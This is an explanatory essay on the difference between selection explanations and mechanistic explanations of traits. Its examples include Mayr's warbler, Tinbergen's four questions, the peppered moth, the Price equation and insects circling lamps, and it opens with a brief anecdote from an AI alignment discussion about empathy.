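# Why "evolution did it" does not explain how a trait works

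## Two questions in one "why"

Biologists explain traits in two main ways. A trait is any feature of an organism, such as a hoof, the ability to digest milk sugar, or flying south in autumn. A selection explanation accounts for why a trait is common in a population in terms of the reproductive advantage its bearers had. A mechanistic explanation accounts for how an organism produces the trait now in terms of the parts involved, what each part does and how they fit together. Either can be a good answer to a "why" question, so it is easy to give one when somebody wanted the other. A person who asks how a trait works may be told that evolution produced it, which is usually true but does not explain how the trait works.

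In 2022, a reader objected to an online essay by two researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them). The essay urged their colleagues to study how human beings come to care about things. People care about one another, and some care about animals, so something in them must produce this. The reader argued that humans and other animals have parental instincts, and empathy in general, because these helped the populations that developed them. An AI system will not go through the same evolutionary pressures, the reader said, so any plan that relies on empathy is naive. One of the researchers replied that the reader had explained "how the behavior may have gotten there, not how the behavior is implemented".

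The author needed to dispute only the step from the history to the conclusion, not the history itself. Whether a machine could have something like empathy depends on which parts of the brain, which rewards and which childhood experiences produce empathy in a person. The reader was right if that process needs something only natural selection can supply, but wrong if engineers could supply it some other way. Knowing that empathy gave human ancestors an advantage does not settle which is true. The author pointed to aeroplanes, which fly although they were never naturally selected for flight. This example refutes the argument as stated, but it does not show that anyone can build an empathic machine. Another participant suspected that whatever makes people kind to each other would not carry over to AI.

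Someone in the same discussion doubted ever having seen a truly mechanistic explanation of anything in human psychology and asked for an example. Another participant gave "Humans are nice because they were selected to be nice" as the non-mechanistic explanation. In the mechanistic version, niceness grew out of particular reward circuits, particular childhood experiences and a particular order of learning. Letters stood in for most of the details: A, B and C for the circuits, and D, E and F for the experiences. The writer admitted to being able to fill in only parts of the story. The example shows why the selection answer is so tempting. People can think of it at once for almost any trait, while the mechanistic answer is incomplete until somebody works out the details.

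### The warbler of 25 August

Biologists had run into the same confusion long before. The Harvard zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961) gave the best-known account of it in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, and he had a professional stake in it. In *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, Brown (2020) places Mayr's article in the period after the discovery of DNA's structure, when molecular biology was booming and evolutionary biology seemed about to lose its central place. Brown reads the article as an attempt to mark out a domain for the study of evolution.

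Mayr divided biology by the questions biologists ask. The functional biologist asks "How?" questions, such as how a joint works or how a DNA molecule transfers information, and experiments on one isolated part while controlling everything else. The evolutionary biologist asks "Why?", which Mayr warned can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". He took the evolutionist to mean the historical "how come?".

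Mayr's example was a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire that started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes for its departure and called them equally legitimate. The ecological cause was that warblers eat insects and would starve if they tried to winter in New Hampshire. The genetic cause was the constitution the species had acquired through evolution, which makes a warbler respond appropriately to the right signals from its surroundings. The intrinsic physiological cause was the bird's response to day length, which makes it ready to leave once the hours of daylight drop below a certain level. The extrinsic physiological cause was a mass of cold air that passed over that day with northerly winds. The sudden drop in temperature triggered the departure of a bird that was already prepared to go.

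Mayr called the day length and the cold air, acting on the state of the bird's body, the proximate causes of the migration. He called the lack of winter food and the bird's genetic disposition the ultimate causes, meaning causes that have a history and that natural selection had built into the system over many thousands of generations. "Ultimate" does not mean more important here. Mayr thought that almost any biological phenomenon has causes of both kinds, and that a complete understanding needs both.

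The four causes are compatible because each explains a different contrast. The cold front explains why the warbler left on the 25th rather than the 20th. The shortening days explain why it left in late August rather than during a cold week in May. Its genetic constitution explains why it left when a screech owl nesting right next to it, with the same days and weather, stayed. Warblers have that constitution because, in past winters, insect-eating birds that stayed behind found nothing to eat.

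The warbler leaves on 25 August because of past winters, since the next January's food shortage has not happened yet and cannot cause it to leave. Ancestors that left in time survived to breed, and their descendants inherited the tendency to leave. The apparent answer to "what for?" is therefore shorthand for an answer to "how come?" Mayr accepted that a migrating bird acts purposefully, in the sense that it carries a genetic programme for doing so, but he denied that historical processes can act purposefully at all.

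The genetic cause fits a little awkwardly in Mayr's list. The warbler's genes are present in August, and they help build and run the body that responds to the cold. Mayr classed the genetic disposition as an ultimate cause because the species acquired those genes in the past, but somebody who studied what they do inside the bird would be studying physiology.

Brown's own example, the single-toed hoof of horses and zebras, is easier to sort. How the hoof develops and how it works in locomotion are proximate questions. Why it has one toe is an ultimate question. One possible answer is that ancestors with smaller second and fourth toes survived and reproduced at higher rates, until those toes shrank and lost their use. That answer doesn't explain how a hoof bears a horse's weight.

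Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology came from opponents who were answering different questions without realising it. He quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who noted that earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Gudernatsch had since shown that feeding a tadpole thyroid gland makes its legs grow at any age, even when it is too young to survive out of water. Loeb's remark reads as a correction, but the experiment doesn't contradict the earlier explanation. It identifies something that triggers leg growth in an individual tadpole, whereas the earlier writers were explaining why frogs and toads have legs. Loeb's mistake is the reverse of the one in the empathy argument, because he used part of the mechanism to reject the adaptation. The experiment does show something the adaptive explanation could not, which is that the legs'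 usefulness on land doesn't trigger their growth, since they grow even in a tadpole that has no use for them.

### Four questions about a gosling

Two years after Mayr's article, the Oxford zoologist Niko Tinbergen, who helped found ethology (the biological study of behaviour), proposed a finer division. In *On aims and methods of Ethology*, Tinbergen (1963) distinguished four problems that any behaviour poses: what causes it in the moment (its mechanism), how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival (its function), and how it evolved (its history in the lineage). Taborsky (2014) explains that Tinbergen added development to a list of three by the biologist Julian Huxley.

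Mayr's article contains a behaviour simple enough to illustrate all four. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow, preferably one that also calls. Biologists call this imprinting, and the behaviour to explain is that the gosling follows the object.

Its mechanism starts with the sight and sound of the object, which set the gosling walking. A complete answer would also cover the eye and ear, the brain tissue that holds some record of the object, the nerves that drive the legs, and how these connect.

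Development covers how the gosling came to have that record. It hatches with the capacity to form one, but without a picture of a goose, and it records whatever moves past soon afterwards. Mayr contrasted this with the young cowbird, which grows up in the nest of a song sparrow or a warbler and, once independent, seeks out other young cowbirds although it has never seen one before. Both species normally end up among their own kind, but they do so by quite different processes, and we can't work out which process a species uses from the advantage of ending up there.

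The likely function of following is protection. A gosling that stays close to an adult has a guard against predators and a guide to food, and goslings that wandered off would have left fewer descendants. Confirming this requires evidence about survival, which watching a gosling walk behind a goose does not provide.

The evolutionary history of imprinting is a matter of ancestry. Ducklings and domestic chicks imprint too, so geese probably inherited the habit from an ancestor they share with ducks and chickens. Someone could establish this and still be wrong about what the habit was good for.

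If following turned out to matter mainly because goslings keep warm under an adult's wings, the answer about function would change, but the account of eye, brain and legs would not. This is no reason to keep the answers separate. Beer (2020) reports in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* that Tinbergen wanted equal attention for each question and for their integration. The four questions have remained in use since then, and people now ask them about machines too. Taborsky, however, thinks that their influence on behavioural biology rests partly on a misunderstanding of the purpose of Tinbergen's article.

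### Two contrasts under one pair of words

Textbooks often sort Tinbergen's questions into Mayr's two categories, with mechanism and development as proximate, and function and evolutionary history as ultimate. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that the two terms now conflate two distinctions. According to Haig, Mayr emphasised the contrast between immediate and historical causes, while many evolutionary biologists use his terms to contrast explanations of mechanism with explanations of adaptive function. Haig recommends giving up "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous.

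In easy cases the ambiguity does no harm. The warbler's hungry winters are historical, and they also explain what migration is good for. The ambiguity does matter for genetic drift, which is change in a population by chance and without any advantage, as when the few carriers of a variant happen to die in a storm. Drift is part of history, but it gives a trait no function. Brown counts it among the possible ultimate causes, next to natural selection. *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design* (2013), a reply in the same debate, treats this as a mistake: ultimate explanations are about what makes a trait adaptive, and admitting drift is an unfortunate result of taking Mayr literally. The two sides need not disagree about any bird or gene, since "ultimate" is being used both for a trait's history and for its function.

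Development is also hard to classify. A week-old gosling follows its mother because it imprinted on her earlier. The imprinting is already over, so the cause is in one sense historical, but it is also part of the mechanism and happened within the bird's own life.

Scholars dispute whether Haig reads Mayr correctly. Scholl and Pigliucci list several distinctions that Mayr could have meant (how versus why, past versus present, different types of cause, different disciplines) and find that Mayr's text does not support the past-versus-present reading, which they attribute to Haig among others. Scholars also disagree more broadly about whether evolution and development are as separate as Mayr's scheme suggests. Either way, Haig is right that when a word can mean "long ago" or "useful", it is better to say which one is meant.

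"Selection explanation" and "mechanistic explanation" are plainer names, and they leave "proximate" and "ultimate" as Mayr's terms for causes within an organism's lifetime and causes in its evolutionary history. Natural selection itself is the process by which a heritable trait becomes more common because its bearers leave more offspring than others do. The function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it, as distinct from everything else the trait does. A gosling that hatches in front of a person may follow the person, and although imprinting has this effect, it is not the function of imprinting. (Mayr's "functional biologist", confusingly, is somebody who studies how things operate, which is to say their mechanism.)

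A mechanism consists of the parts and activities that produce a trait or behaviour. "Implementation", the term used in the empathy argument, means the same thing. Development covers the processes that build a trait within one lifetime, including learning, so a gosling's development includes what it learns on its first day as well as the growth of its wings.

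## How selection explains why a trait is common

The peppered moth has a pale form, speckled with black, and a dark form called the melanic. In Britain the dark form became common while nineteenth-century industry was blackening the trees with soot, and it has quickly become rare again since about 1970. Biologists explain both changes by natural selection, using the same steps each time.

The moths vary in colour, with some dark and some pale. They inherit their colour through a gene whose dominant version makes a moth dark, so dark parents tend to have dark offspring. On clean bark, birds find dark moths more easily than pale ones, so dark moths are less likely to survive and reproduce. The next generation therefore contains a slightly smaller share of dark moths, and that share falls again the following year.

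The explanation fails if any of these steps is missing. If dark moths were dark only because soot had settled on their wings, birds could eat every one of them this summer without changing the colours of next summer's moths. *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* (Rama, 2025) quotes the philosopher Marc Artiga's definition of biological function, which also requires that the trait's effect itself contributed to reproduction. Otherwise, any trait that successful animals happened to have would count as having a function.

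Selection can only spread a variant that already exists. Genetic evidence suggests that melanism in British peppered moths goes back to a single mutation, according to *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012). Bird predation can explain why that mutant's descendants became common in sooty places, but not why the mutation happened.

### The arithmetic of a small advantage

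How fast a trait spreads depends on how large its advantage is. The simplest case is a population of haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, and which reproduce without mating. A fraction p of them has the trait. For every offspring that an individual without the trait leaves, an individual with it leaves 1 + s on average, where s is the selection coefficient. Carriers then contribute p(1 + s) to the next generation and the others contribute 1 − p. These add up to 1 + ps, so the carriers' new share is

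p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

Suppose s is 0.05, a 5% advantage. If 1% of the population has the trait now, about 1.05% will have it in the next generation. If 50% has it, about 51.2% will have it in the next generation. The gain is largest at middle frequencies because selection depends on there being many individuals both with and without the trait.

The pattern is easier to see in the odds, which are the number of carriers for each non-carrier. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives

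p′ / (1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p / (1 − p),

so the odds grow by exactly 5% every generation, like money at compound interest. Going from 1% to 99% means going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, a 9,801-fold increase. The number of generations is ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 188. Half of that time goes on getting from 1% to 50%. With an advantage of 1% the whole journey takes about 924 generations. (Moths have two copies of each gene, which makes the sums longer and changes the pace, but the logic is the same.)

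This calculation does not describe the trait. The answer is 188 generations for a thicker shell, a faster enzyme or a habit of freezing when a shadow passes, if each confers a 5% advantage. Someone who knew p and s for every generation since the trait appeared could not tell from them whether it was a pigment or a behaviour.

The calculation doesn't describe where the advantage comes from either. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes two kinds of law. Consequence laws describe what selection does to a population once the advantages are given, as the recursion does. Source laws describe the circumstances that create an advantage. He compares these to laws in physics, where gravity and electricity have their own source laws, while F = ma describes what any force does to a body.

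Sober's example of a source law is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. In a randomly mating population where sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, selection favors producing equal numbers of each. Every child has one father and one mother, so if daughters outnumber sons, the average son has more children than the average daughter, and parents who produce extra sons end up with more grandchildren. A good selection explanation includes a reason like this for why the trait was advantageous.

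The recursion also assumes that offspring are exactly like their parents. The Price equation, named after George Price, drops that assumption and handles traits that vary by degree:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is an individual's measurement for the trait, such as its height, and w is the number of offspring it leaves. A bar marks an average over the parents, so Δz̄ is the change in average height from one generation to the next. Without the bar, Δz is the difference between one parent's height and the average height of its offspring. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of offspring number and height, which is positive when taller individuals leave more offspring. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average of Δz over all parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

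For example, in a population of four self-fertilising plants, two might be 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other two are 20 cm tall and leave three each. The average height is 15 cm, the average number of offspring is 2, and the covariance between height and number of offspring is 5. If every seedling grows to its parent's height, the transmission term is zero and the average height rises by 5/2, or 2.5 cm, to 17.5 cm. Averaging the heights of the eight offspring gives the same result, since six are 20 cm tall and two are 10 cm tall.

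Now suppose the tall plants were tall only because they stood in better soil, and seeds land in good and poor soil at random. The offspring of both short and tall plants will average 15 cm. The covariance is still 5, because tall plants still left more offspring, but the transmission term is −5, so the average height doesn't change. The average can even fall while selection favours height. If height is heritable but the tall plants' many seedlings crowd one another and reach only 16 cm, the transmission term is −6 and the new average is 14.5 cm.

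The equation's transmission term includes the effects of inheritance and development. It adds up how much mutation, soil, crowding and (in animals) learning make offspring differ from their parents. The equation uses only the height of each plant, so it does not explain how a seed grows into a plant of that height.

### Majerus's moths

Anyone who claims that selection made a trait common needs evidence about the ancestral population. *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, a chapter of Sober's textbook, applies this requirement to E. O. Wilson's suggestion that people are xenophobic, easy to indoctrinate and aggressive because there was selection for these traits. For this to be true of xenophobia, members of an ancestral population must have differed in how xenophobic they were, the more xenophobic ones must have been fitter, and the trait must have been heritable. The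 fact that many people are xenophobic now does not show that any of these conditions held.

Biologists could measure selection on the peppered moth in the field. Experiments in the mid-twentieth century had shown that birds attack the moths and that moths that don't match their background are more vulnerable. But by the 1990s many biologists had doubts. Experimenters had released moths at unnaturally high densities, often put them on tree trunks, where critics said moths do not normally rest, and sometimes pinned dead ones there. Migration or some physiological difference between the forms might also have accounted for much of the change. One author suggested that bats caused the selection.

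The geneticist Michael Majerus designed an experiment to meet these objections and ran it for six years in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge. He died in 2009 before publishing the results, and Cook and colleagues analysed them. Each night Majerus released one moth into each of 12 netting sleeves, placed around branches picked at random from about a hundred. Before dawn he removed the sleeves and any moths resting on the netting, and noted where the others sat. Four hours after sunrise he checked whether they were still there. Peppered moths rarely fly by day unless greatly disturbed, so he presumed that predators had eaten the missing ones. Through binoculars he saw birds of nine species, including robins, blackbirds and great tits, take about 26% of the moths that disappeared.

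He released 4,864 moths. Over the six years, 963 of the 4,522 pale moths (21%) and 100 of the 342 dark ones (29%) disappeared. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 9% lower than a pale one's (95% confidence interval about 3% to 16%). The probability of so large a difference by chance was 0.003. Moths live for several days, so the daily disadvantage adds up. The local decline in dark moths implied a disadvantage of 10 to 20% per generation, and this level of predation was enough to account for that. In light traps nearby, the dark form fell from about 12% of the catch in 2001 to about 1% in 2007.

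Majerus also checked the rival ideas. While climbing trees to set up the sleeves, he recorded where 135 wild moths were resting and found 35% of them on trunks, so the older experiments were less unnatural than they had seemed. In a separate experiment, bats ate 419 moths and showed no significant preference for either colour.

Majerus ran the experiment in only one garden, and nobody saw most of the moths disappear. The garden was also unpolluted, so the experiment is direct evidence about the decline of the dark form but only indirect evidence about its rise a century earlier. Still, the result could have gone the other way, which would have counted against the bird hypothesis. Majerus needed to know which moths were dark, but not how a moth makes its pigment.

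### Adaptive stories and by-products

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused their fellow biologists of breaking organisms into separate traits, inventing a use for each one and treating a plausible story as an established explanation.

One of their cases concerned mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. Before laying, the returning males attacked the dummy and were also aggressive towards their mates. After laying, they attacked the dummy less and their mates hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, because afterwards the rival can no longer father them.

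Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male may simply have learned to recognise the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers later repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found that males were not aggressive towards their mates at any stage. They suggested that males of both species were behaving sensibly, because replacement females were scarce in their species and plentiful in Barash's. They did not conclude that the original story might be wrong.

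A trait may also spread or persist as a by-product, because it comes with something else that selection favoured. Selection for larger bodies in mice, for example, also produces larger brains, without any selection for brain size. "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" compares by-products to the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Mounting a dome on rounded arches always creates these spaces, called spandrels, and artists at St Mark's filled them with mosaics suited to their shape. A by-product may turn out to be useful, as the spandrels did for the mosaicists, but that use does not explain why it is there.

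Chance matters as well. The haploid calculation above began with the variant at 1%, and most new mutations never become that common. Gould and Lewontin put the probability that a new favourable mutation will establish itself at about 2s, where s is its selective advantage. A new variant with a 5% advantage therefore dies out about nine times out of ten. So a trait's usefulness does not guarantee that it will evolve.

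Critics call the habit of looking first for a use "adaptationism". Its defenders replied that this was a caricature, since they had always accepted that drift and by-products occur. Gould and Lewontin had anticipated this reply, arguing that their colleagues accepted these things in principle but ignored them when faced with an actual organism. A better defence is that scientists normally try another hypothesis after one fails, and that asking what a part is for has often been a good way to find out. Gould and Lewontin partly concede this when they say that the newer adaptive accounts of shells and antlers they list "may all be right".

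Their own alternatives need testing too. They thought *Tyrannosaurus* probably had tiny front legs as a by-product of growing a larger head and hind legs, and they described how to test this but did not report a test. Their target, as Gould later described it in *The Pattern of Life's History*, was the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself. Their criticism undermines the bluebird explanation but not the moth explanation.

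### Round marbles that happen to be red

The word "selected" is ambiguous because, in one sense, selection favours by-products too. Sober therefore distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it are fitter, on average, than those without it, and selection for a trait when having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better.

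He illustrated the difference with a toy that sorts objects by size or shape. In one version, marbles are poured through a sieve with round holes. All the round marbles are red, and the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles come out, so there was selection of red marbles, but the sieve let them through because they were round and would have let a round green marble through too.

In that batch, shape and colour are perfectly correlated. The selection term of the Price equation would have the same value for both, because a covariance measures how a trait and success vary together, not what caused the success. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was fatal to explanations by natural selection. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reports Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's claim that when two traits are perfectly correlated in a population, there cannot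 be selection for one and not the other. Fodor had argued earlier that only a mind that chose between the traits, or a law about which traits are fitter, could determine which one was selected for. Nature has no such mind, and he thought there were no such laws.

The sieve is a good answer to this. It has no mind, yet Fodor himself accepted that it sorts for shape because of how it works. Sober asks why birds, weather and parasites can't do the same in nature. As for laws, Fodor looked for ones like "being small is fitter than being big", which are obviously hopeless because they leave out the environment. Generalisations are possible once the conditions are specified, as they are in Fisher's model. In practice, a biologist who only observes a population may still be unable to tell which of two traits was selected for if they always occur together. Somebody has to find or create a case where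 one occurs without the other, like a green round marble.

Majerus's experiment comes close to isolating the effect of colour, but doesn't quite do so. He compared dark moths with pale moths, and the gene that darkens the wings might have other effects. If it also made moths choose more exposed perches, birds would eat more dark moths for a reason other than colour. He found no significant difference in where the two forms rested, which counts against this explanation, but the numbers behind that finding have not survived.

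The same distinction separates a trait's function from its other effects. Rama repeats the usual example of the heart. Every heart that pumped blood also thumped, but only the pumping helped the animal reproduce.

### What "evolution did it" leaves unsaid

A selection explanation identifies a variant, the alternative it competed with, and something in the surroundings that gave the variant's bearers an advantage. Saying "evolution did it" identifies none of these. It does not even imply that the trait was ever useful, because traits can also evolve by drift or as by-products of other traits.

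"Evolution did it" can also be said of any trait. People feel for strangers in distress, and one could say evolution did it because groups whose members helped one another did well. If people felt nothing for strangers, one could say evolution did that too, because it kept them from wasting food on other people's children. An observation supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis gave some reason to expect it. An explanation that would have been given for the opposite trait as well gave no reason to expect this one, so finding the trait doesn't support the explanation.

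The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general problem in a series of essays in 2007. In *Fake Explanations*, a physics instructor turns around a metal plate next to a hot radiator before the students come in. When they touch it, the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. To explain this, some students suggest convection, others suggest strange metals, and one says something about heat conduction.

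Heat conduction is a real process that physicists use to make exact predictions, and it would normally lead anyone to expect the near side of the plate to be warmer. The student used the words for a plate that was hot at the wrong end, and would have used them just as readily if the right end had been hot. According to a later summary of the essay, a real explanation restricts what we should expect to see, while a fake one could equally have "explained" the opposite.

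Like heat conduction in the story, evolution is a real process with a mathematical theory, but people can still give its name as an answer without explaining anything. The bluebird researchers came close to doing this when they said that two contrary results were both consistent with evolutionary theory, and presumed that the results of any careful study would be. A hypothesis about a particular selection pressure is more open to being proved wrong. If birds hunting by sight are the cause, dark moths should do worse on clean bark and better on sooty bark, and researchers can test this by counting moths.

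"Evolution did it" is a substantial claim, with a great deal of evidence behind it, to somebody who thinks a designer made the moths. But it is the wrong answer for somebody who already accepts evolution and wants to know about this trait.

### Does selection explain why this moth is pale?

Even if selection by birds explains why most moths near Cambridge are pale, philosophers have argued since 1984 about whether it also explains why a particular moth is pale. That year, in *The Nature of Selection*, Sober argued that it doesn't. He compared selection to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but to explain why Sam, one of the children, can read, we would have to ask about his lessons.

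Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, sets out the reasoning behind Sober's answer. Suppose each organism has one parent and copies its trait. Selection favours trait G over its rival B, so an organism with G has two offspring while one with B dies childless. If selection had favoured B instead, the G parent might have left no offspring, and those two would never have existed. Or it might have had them anyway, and they would still have been G. No change in selection alone would have given those same two individuals trait B. So selection explains why there are G individuals rather than B individuals, and inheritance explains why each of them is G.

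The philosopher Karen Neander objected that Sober treated selection as a single pass through a sieve, when it is cumulative over many generations. Once selection has made a variant common, there are many more individuals in which the next improvement can occur, so selection helps build complex traits that would otherwise hardly ever have arisen. Neander argued that if selection helps explain how opposable thumbs came to exist, it also helps explain why you have them.

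Birch also disagrees with Sober but objects to a different step, Sober's test for whether a cause is relevant. By that test, selection helps explain why an individual has G rather than B only if different selection would have given that individual B. Birch uses the example of a dark moth whose parents both carried the dark version of the gene to show that this test is too strict. The parents' genes clearly help to explain the moth's colour. But suppose that selection against pale moths was so strong that pale parents would have died before breeding. Then, if the parents had been pale, this moth would not have existed at all, rather than being pale. Sober's test therefore has the absurd implication that the parents' genes are irrelevant to their offspring's colour.

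Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which is to tell the most plausible story in which the alternative happens and see what would have had to change. For a bat to have feathers rather than fur, its ancestors would have needed different mutations and also different selection, since the half-feathered intermediates would not have lasted long under the actual conditions. So selection helps explain why this bat has fur. Birch thinks this is important because a biologist could know everything about how a chameleon grows its tongue and claws and still be amazed that it hatches so well equipped for catching flies.

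It is unclear in what sense the feathered animal in Birch's story is the same bat, since its history diverged from the real bat's many generations before it was born. Sober's side assumes that an organism could not have had different parents, and his opponents have often treated this assumption as a weakness of his side alone. But as Helgeson (2015) points out in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, anyone who says that selection explains why this bat has fur rather than feathers also has to say what would make the feathered animal the same bat. Helgeson finds that none of Sober's opponents has properly done so.

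Helgeson suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions. Sober asks why an individual has one trait rather than that same individual having another. Many of his opponents ask only why it has the trait. Helgeson's suggestion seems right for much of the dispute, although Birch addresses Sober's contrast directly. Both sides accept that selection can explain why most of the moths near Cambridge are pale, and that a particular moth is pale because of the genes it inherited and what they did while its wings were forming.

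## How a mechanism explains what a trait does

A full account of what a moth's genes do while its wings form would describe a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives one of the most cited definitions of the word. A mechanism, on this definition, consists of parts (called entities) and activities, organised so that they lead regularly from some starting conditions to an outcome.

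Parts are things like proteins, nerves and muscles. Activities are what the parts do to bring about a change, and scientists usually name them with verbs such as "bind", "push" and "open". Organisation includes where the parts lie and which way they face, as well as the order, speed and duration of the activities. "Regularly" means that the mechanism always or nearly always works in the same way under the same conditions.

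The main example is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The channel is a protein in the cell's membrane, and one stretch of it is a corkscrew with evenly spaced positive charges. When a signal spreading along the cell makes the inside less negative, the change in voltage repels these charges, and the corkscrew turns and opens a pore. The protein then bends, which moves a hairpin-shaped stretch of it into the pore. The charges on the hairpin let sodium through but not other ions. Sodium flows in until the inside of the cell is about 50 millivolts positive.

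Each step in this account produces the next. In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows would stand for activities, and a biologist who couldn't name one of those activities would have a gap in the explanation. Neurobiologists take the behaviour of molecules and ions as understood, so the account stops there. Somebody who studies whole animals may reasonably stop earlier, at nerves and muscles.

### Gaps and wrong answers

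Machamer and colleagues call a description with gaps a sketch. The explanation of niceness was a sketch because it had letters in place of the details.

Biologists had only a sketch of the mechanism before they discovered how cells make proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram showing where the energy for building the chain came from and where in the cell it was built, but the diagram included nothing that could put the amino acids in order. The following year James Watson proposed that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, could order them because it had holes of different shapes along its length. Each amino acid would drop into a hole that fitted it and then bond with its neighbours.

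Watson's proposal filled the gap, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in the ribosomes, where the cell builds its proteins, and this RNA turned out to be very similar even in species whose DNA is very different. RNA this similar would have similar holes, which could hardly produce such different proteins. The order of the amino acids comes from messenger RNA, a copy of a stretch of DNA. Small RNA molecules, each carrying an amino acid, pair up with the messenger RNA through weak chemical bonds. So a mechanism can be complete and easy to follow without being the one cells use.

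Biologists work out a mechanism mostly by interfering with its parts. They block a receptor with a drug, remove a gene, or alter nerve cells so that light can switch them on, and then see what happens to the behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) mentions these three methods among others. Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism of a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and producing the behaviour changes the part. The sodium channel meets both conditions. Pufferfish poison blocks the channel and stops the nerve cell from firing, and making the cell fire opens the channel.

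Either half of the test alone would count things that are not part of the mechanism. People whose hearts have stopped can't recognise faces, but the heart is not part of the mechanism of face recognition, and showing somebody a face normally has little effect on the heart. Recognising a friend may make somebody smile, but holding back the smile would not stop the recognition.

### Why insects circle a lamp

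People have used lights to trap insects since Roman times and have proposed several mechanisms for why the traps work. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) lists four popular ones. Insects may fly toward a lamp because they take it for an escape route, like a gap in the leaves. They may mistake it for the moon, which they use as a compass. The lamp's heat may attract them. Or the light may blind them, so that they fly erratically and crash nearby.

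The compass account is the cleverest of these. The moon is so far away that an insect keeping it at a fixed angle flies in a straight line. A lamp is close, so its direction changes as the insect moves, and the insect has to keep turning. If it holds the lamp at an angle α from its heading, its distance from the lamp after turning through an angle φ around it is

r = r₀ e^(−φ cot α),

where r₀ is the distance at the start and φ is in radians. This is a logarithmic spiral. With the lamp at 80° from its heading, the insect would be about a third as far away after each full circuit. At exactly 90° it would fly in a circle, so seeing an insect circle a lamp does not rule out the compass.

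For a long time researchers could not choose between these accounts, because it is hard to track a small animal in three dimensions in the dark. In Costa Rica, Fabian and colleagues filmed wild insects with pairs of high-speed cameras and infrared light, which they assumed the insects couldn't see. They made 477 recordings of insects from ten orders. In a London laboratory, they glued a tiny L-shaped frame with three reflective markers to the backs of moths and dragonflies, then flew them around a lamp in a tent two metres across. Eight infrared cameras recorded the markers' positions 240 times a second, and from these the researchers worked out where each insect was and which way its back was pointing.

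The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp's direction, with their backs tilted towards it, and rarely flew straight at it. To measure the tilt, the researchers used an index that is 1 when the back leans directly towards the lamp and −1 when it leans directly away. The four main species scored between 0.79 and 0.84. Common darter dragonflies, which fly by day, scored 0.84 with the lamp on and 0.17 in the dark. Yellow underwing moths normally banked at about 14°, but at about 48° near the lamp.

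Biologists already knew from tethered insects that most flying species turn their backs towards the brightest thing they can see. They call this the dorsal light response. Outdoors, the brightest region is usually the sky, even at night, so the response helps keep an insect the right way up. Near a lamp, it makes the insect tilt its back towards the lamp. The insect's wings push it in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, forwards and towards its back, so when it tilts it also accelerates towards the lamp.

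The effect depends on where the insect is relative to the lamp. If the lamp is to one side, the sideways push bends the insect's path into an orbit. If the insect is flying away from the lamp, turning its back towards the light pitches its head up, and it climbs steeply, loses speed and stalls. If it flies over the lamp, it rolls or pitches upside down and dives into the ground. Fabian and colleagues saw all three patterns. In 41 recordings without a lamp, they saw three stalls and neither of the other patterns.

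### Moving the light

These observations fit the dorsal light response, and the researchers tested it further by changing the position of the light. When they shone an ultraviolet lamp down onto a white sheet on the ground, insects flying over it flipped over and crashed. When they shone it up onto a sheet stretched overhead, insects flew along underneath in nearly straight lines, whereas insects seeking out light should have flown up to the sheet. Beneath the sheet, the typical insect flew 1.2 metres for every metre of straight-line distance it covered, compared with 3.2 metres around a bare lamp.

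They also put small insects, including bees, flies and mayflies, in a clear box. With ultraviolet light from above, all flew up steadily. With the light from below, all but the vinegar flies tipped over soon after take-off and crashed. The flies that crashed over ultraviolet light did not tip over or crash over a white LED, so in flies the response seems to depend on short wavelengths.

To test the compass account, the researchers hung up two lamps. When an insect was circling one, they switched that lamp off and the other on. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep the light on the same side of its body. In 37 recordings the insect began circling the new lamp, and in 25 of these it reversed direction, putting the light on its other side. Most of the 37 insects were butterflies, which is a weakness because the compass account was mainly about animals that navigate at night, but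 9 of the 12 night-flying moths also reversed.

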